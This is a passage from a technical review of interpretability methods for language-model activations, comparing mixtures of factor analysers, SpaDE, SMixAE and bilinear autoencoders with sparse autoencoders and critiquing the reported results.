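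MFA also tiles broad concepts. Shafran and colleagues found that a broad concept such as emotion usually spans several components, and neighbouring components tend to have related meanings. As with SAE latents, a reader still has to work out which components belong together, although each component covers more than a single direction can.

This makes it risky to equate a concept with one component. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, makes this equation with an MFA of 9,000 components. For each concept, it selects the component whose average responsibility is highest on examples of the concept relative to other examples, and uses that component's centroid and subspace as the concept's representation. If the concept spans several components, this finds only part of it.

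MFA did well on practical tests, even though it was trained without labels. One set of tasks tests whether a method can locate the part of an activation that carries a given variable, and checks the answer by changing that part. MFA outperformed large SAEs, beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks, and often came close to distributed alignment search, the leading supervised method. The subspace edits in the recurrent networks used a version of the same search.

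For steering, Shafran and colleagues move the activation towards a component's centroid:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

In most settings this steered better than SAE latents, typically scoring about twice as high on producing coherent text that expresses the intended concept. One plausible reason is that the centroid lies in a region with many real activations, so the edit is less likely to push the activation off its manifold.

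At $\alpha = 0.5$, the same formula halves everything else in the activation, including features unrelated to the concept, whereas adding a latent's direction leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Shafran and colleagues can also move the activation within a component's subspace. This doesn't shrink the rest of the activation, but it changes the variation inside a region and doesn't move the activation to a new one.

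These tests suit MFA better than the synthetic one does because they test for one concept at a time, so a method can do well without accounting for whatever else is present. The synthetic test scores every feature in every sum. If a language model's activations are sums of many features, as most of the evidence from SAEs suggests, MFA may be a good tool for finding regions and moving between them but still describe the contents of an activation poorly.

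An MFA with 32,000 components has about 350,000 vectors, comparable to a large SAE, so the number of components doesn't determine which description is simpler. Shafran and colleagues argue that MFA's description of an activation is easier to read because it consists of a region and a position within it. In their comparison, people reading the context could not directly interpret 75 per cent of the active SAE latents on average. Some of those latents may still represent real features that MFA misses.

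### Distance to prototypes

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, for two situations that ordinary SAEs handle badly. Sometimes no flat boundary separates a concept from the others, as with the inner clusters that ReLU and JumpReLU latents could not isolate. Concepts can also differ in dimension and so need different numbers of latents.

Each SpaDE latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space. The latent's value depends on how close the activation is to it:

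$$z_i = \max\big(-\lambda\|x - w_i\|^2 - \tau,\ 0\big), \qquad \sum_i z_i = 1$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. The encoder computes $\tau$ separately for each activation so that the values add up to 1. This operation, called sparsemax, sets the values for distant prototypes to exactly zero.

With prototypes at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and $\lambda = 1$, an activation at 0.9 gives them values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, respectively. A decoder that returns the prototypes themselves then reconstructs 0.9 exactly. An activation at 1 uses only the middle prototype. A latent whose prototype is surrounded by others therefore fires only in a limited region, and an inner cluster can have its own latent. The number of active latents is not fixed in advance, so it can vary between activations.

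Hindupur and colleagues report that SpaDE kept clear boundaries between concepts when they grouped data points by the similarity of their latent values. However, SpaDE assumes that different concepts lie apart. If two features add together, their sum may be far from the prototypes for both. The latent values add up to 1, so the decoder returns a weighted average of fixed points and has much the same difficulty as MFA. Fel and colleagues did not include SpaDE in their synthetic test, but it would probably need prototypes for combinations of features.

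SpaDE also lacks a simple measure of a feature's strength. Doubling the activation doubles the latents in an SAE without biases, but in SpaDE it moves the activation to a point where different prototypes may be closest. This could be useful if magnitude carries meaning, but it is awkward for a feature whose intensity varies, such as the weekday cone. Steering would also be less direct, because raising one latent means lowering the others to keep their total at 1.

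SpaDE is designed to tile, with latents that cover neighbouring regions, so it represents a circle as a ring of prototypes. This may help someone who wants clean detectors for particular values, but it doesn't provide a single unit for the circle.

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues also consider data spread over a union of manifolds, and prove that the best solutions of their model recover certain kinds of such data. On images and language model activations, the model's latents were sparser than those of comparable autoencoders, and reconstruction was no worse. Each point in a union lies on one manifold, so the theorem doesn't by itself cover data whose points are sums of points from several manifolds.

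### Small nonlinear experts

Francel proposed SMixAE in 2026 to find manifolds in language models without supervision. It allows several units to contribute at once. The encoder applies a linear map and a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values without setting them to zero, then divides the result among a set of experts. Each expert compresses its share into a code of a few coordinates. The model keeps the codes with the largest norms across a batch of activations and decodes them back to the original space.

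The experts resemble blocks. On Fel and colleagues' synthetic test, SMixAE did much better than MFA, with an average $R^2$ of 0.71, and also well above the SAE's 0.53. Francel had already noted that SMixAE failed on this kind of task.

Fel and colleagues removed the LeakyReLU from SMixAE, so that the model treated positive and negative values the same way, and they selected a fixed number of experts for each activation instead of for the whole batch. The score rose to 0.85. They take this as support for block sparsity, since both changes make SMixAE more like their Vanilla design.

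The test favours the second change because every test activation contains exactly four features. Choosing experts across a batch lets some activations use more experts than others, which has no benefit here but could help in a language model, where the number of features probably varies. Fel and colleagues report the two changes together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed. A nonlinear encoder may also be worth keeping for features that a linear one cannot select, but the synthetic features do not test this.

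Of the designs in this section, SMixAE keeps the most advantages of the sparse linear sum. It still adds the contributions of its parts, and researchers can examine the coordinates of its experts. However, its encoder is harder to analyse because each coordinate is a nonlinear function of the activation.

### Quadratic latents

Bilinear autoencoders change what the latents measure. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation:

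$$z_i = x^{\top} W_i\, x$$

The simplest case is the square of a projection, $(w \cdot x)^2$, which is large for activations far along $w$ in either direction. An SAE needs two latents to cover a line through the origin, as with the opposed pairs of dense latents in Gemma 2. One quadratic latent covers the whole line, but you can't tell from its value which side the activation is on.

Combining squares lets a latent represent curved regions. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane of a circle, then $(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$ is the squared distance from the origin within that plane, so it has the same value at every point of a circle centred on the origin. One latent can therefore stay active around the whole circle, which no single SAE latent can do. Subtracting the second square from the first gives a latent whose value rises with the size of $x$'s component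 along $w_1$ and falls with the size of its component along $w_2$.

The autoencoder reconstructs $X = xx^{\top}$, the matrix of all products of pairs of entries in $x$, as the sum $\hat X = \sum_i z_i W_i$. So the sum is still linear, but in the products. For an activation with 1,024 entries, the matrix has about a million. Training avoids building it, because the error depends only on the latent values and the similarities between the $W_i$:

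$$\|\hat X - X\|^2 = z^{\top} K z - 2\|z\|^2 + \|x\|^4, \qquad K_{ij} = \langle W_i, W_j\rangle$$

The main advantage is that one can study a latent's geometry without running text through the model. The eigenvectors of $W_i$ give the directions the latent responds to, and the eigenvalues give their weights. The plane of a circle would be part of the latent, so researchers would not have to search for it afterwards.

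Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, go further and argue that one such latent can achieve subspace capture of a circle. The latent can identify the right plane, but it doesn't meet Bhalla and colleagues' definition, which requires the latent values to reconstruct every point. Its value is the same all the way round the circle, so it contains no information about the angle. By a short calculation, this latent accounts for half of the squared size of the circle's product matrix. Two more quadratic latents would supply the other half, with values proportional to $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$.

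Those values repeat every 180 degrees. On a centred ring of twelve evenly spaced months, January and July would have identical latents. Products between the activation's components in the plane and its other components could distinguish the two months, so the information need not be lost, but the latents for the circle would no longer contain it. Dooms and colleagues find where an activation lies by projecting the original activation onto the latent's leading eigenvectors.

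### What bilinear autoencoders found

Dooms and Gauderis trained their first versions on layer 18 of Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model. They looked for groups of latents that interacted during reconstruction, combined about ten at a time, and plotted activations in the three strongest directions of each combination. Of the roughly 50 combinations they inspected, most were mainly linear, with one or a few directions standing out from a cloud. About half also showed some nonlinear structure. The best examples include an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different senses of "new".

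That is a much higher yield than Engels and colleagues got from thousands of clusters, but they were looking for irreducible features with a clear interpretation, whereas any visible clustering or bending could count here.

The 2026 version learns the combinations during training. Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of latent on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Atomic latents use the simplest quadratic form, composite latents combine a few base forms, and unrestricted latents can combine all of them. Composite latents use about 16 base forms each on average, with 0.1 per cent of the mixing weights nonzero. At every layer they tested, unrestricted latents reconstructed best and atomic latents worst. Results on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B were similar.

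They take this as evidence that meaningful manifolds spread over many more dimensions than their intrinsic dimension requires. There are simpler explanations. Each version includes the previous one as a special case, so more freedom should reduce the error whatever the data look like. Ordinary one-dimensional features would also produce the pattern if they occur together. If an activation is $a + b$, its product matrix is

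$$(a+b)(a+b)^{\top} = aa^{\top} + bb^{\top} + ab^{\top} + ba^{\top}$$

The last two terms are cross terms, which depend on both features. They make up half of the matrix's squared size for two perpendicular features of equal length, and three-quarters for four such features. Latents that combine many directions can represent these terms better, even if every feature is a straight line. Bilinear autoencoders therefore have trouble with sums too, but for a different reason from MFA.

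The comparison with ordinary SAEs is also hard to interpret. At most layers, most bilinear versions reconstructed the product matrix better than a TopK SAE limited to 32 active latents per token. But the SAE was trained to reconstruct the activation, not its products. The bilinear versions also have no such limit, so all 8,192 latents can be active on a token, although training encourages each one to be selective.

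Dooms and colleagues also prove that quadratic latents are exponentially more selective than linear ones in high dimensions, but this apparent advantage comes from using the same threshold for both, comparing $(w \cdot x)^2 > \tau$ with $w \cdot x > \tau$. At a threshold of 0.5, the quadratic latent requires a projection of at least 0.71 in size, while the linear one requires only 0.5. If both required 0.71, the quadratic latent would fire exactly twice as often on evenly spread data, because it responds in both directions.

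Five dimensions captured most of the typical composite latent at layer 18, though some latents needed more. Unrestricted latents used nearly all the dimensions available, so low-dimensional latents appeared only when training required them. One composite latent distinguishes uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place. Another covers "de" in names, with examples ranging from "Catherine de' Medici" to the English "of" in "Joan of Arc". Many others are close to linear or consist of separate clusters.

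Individual latents were not stable across autoencoders with different sparsity penalties. Only 15 to 50 per cent of the latents' content matched, although the overall structure they captured agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues also found unstable latents within a stable subspace in GPT-2. Larger units evidently don't remove the ambiguity about how to divide that subspace.

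The most serious practical drawback of bilinear autoencoders is that they lack a simple decoder. An SAE returns an activation that researchers can put back into the model to see how its predictions change. A bilinear autoencoder returns a matrix that is generally not the product of any vector with itself. Researchers could use the matrix's leading eigenvector to approximate the activation, but its sign would be unknown because $x$ and $-x$ have the same products. Setting a quadratic latent to a chosen value is similarly ambiguous, since many activations produce that value.

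Scaling is also a concern because the product matrix grows with the square of the activation's size. When Dooms and colleagues moved from Qwen, whose activations have 1,024 entries, to Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048, without adding latents, reconstruction became much worse for both their method and the SAE. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so its product matrix would be 16 times as large as Qwen's.

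Neither study tested whether the language model uses the structures that the latents capture. Dooms and colleagues think the most useful next step is to remove latents and measure the effect on the model. They hope that knowing a latent's geometry will make steering more reliable, but this would first require choosing a way to turn an edited latent back into an activation.
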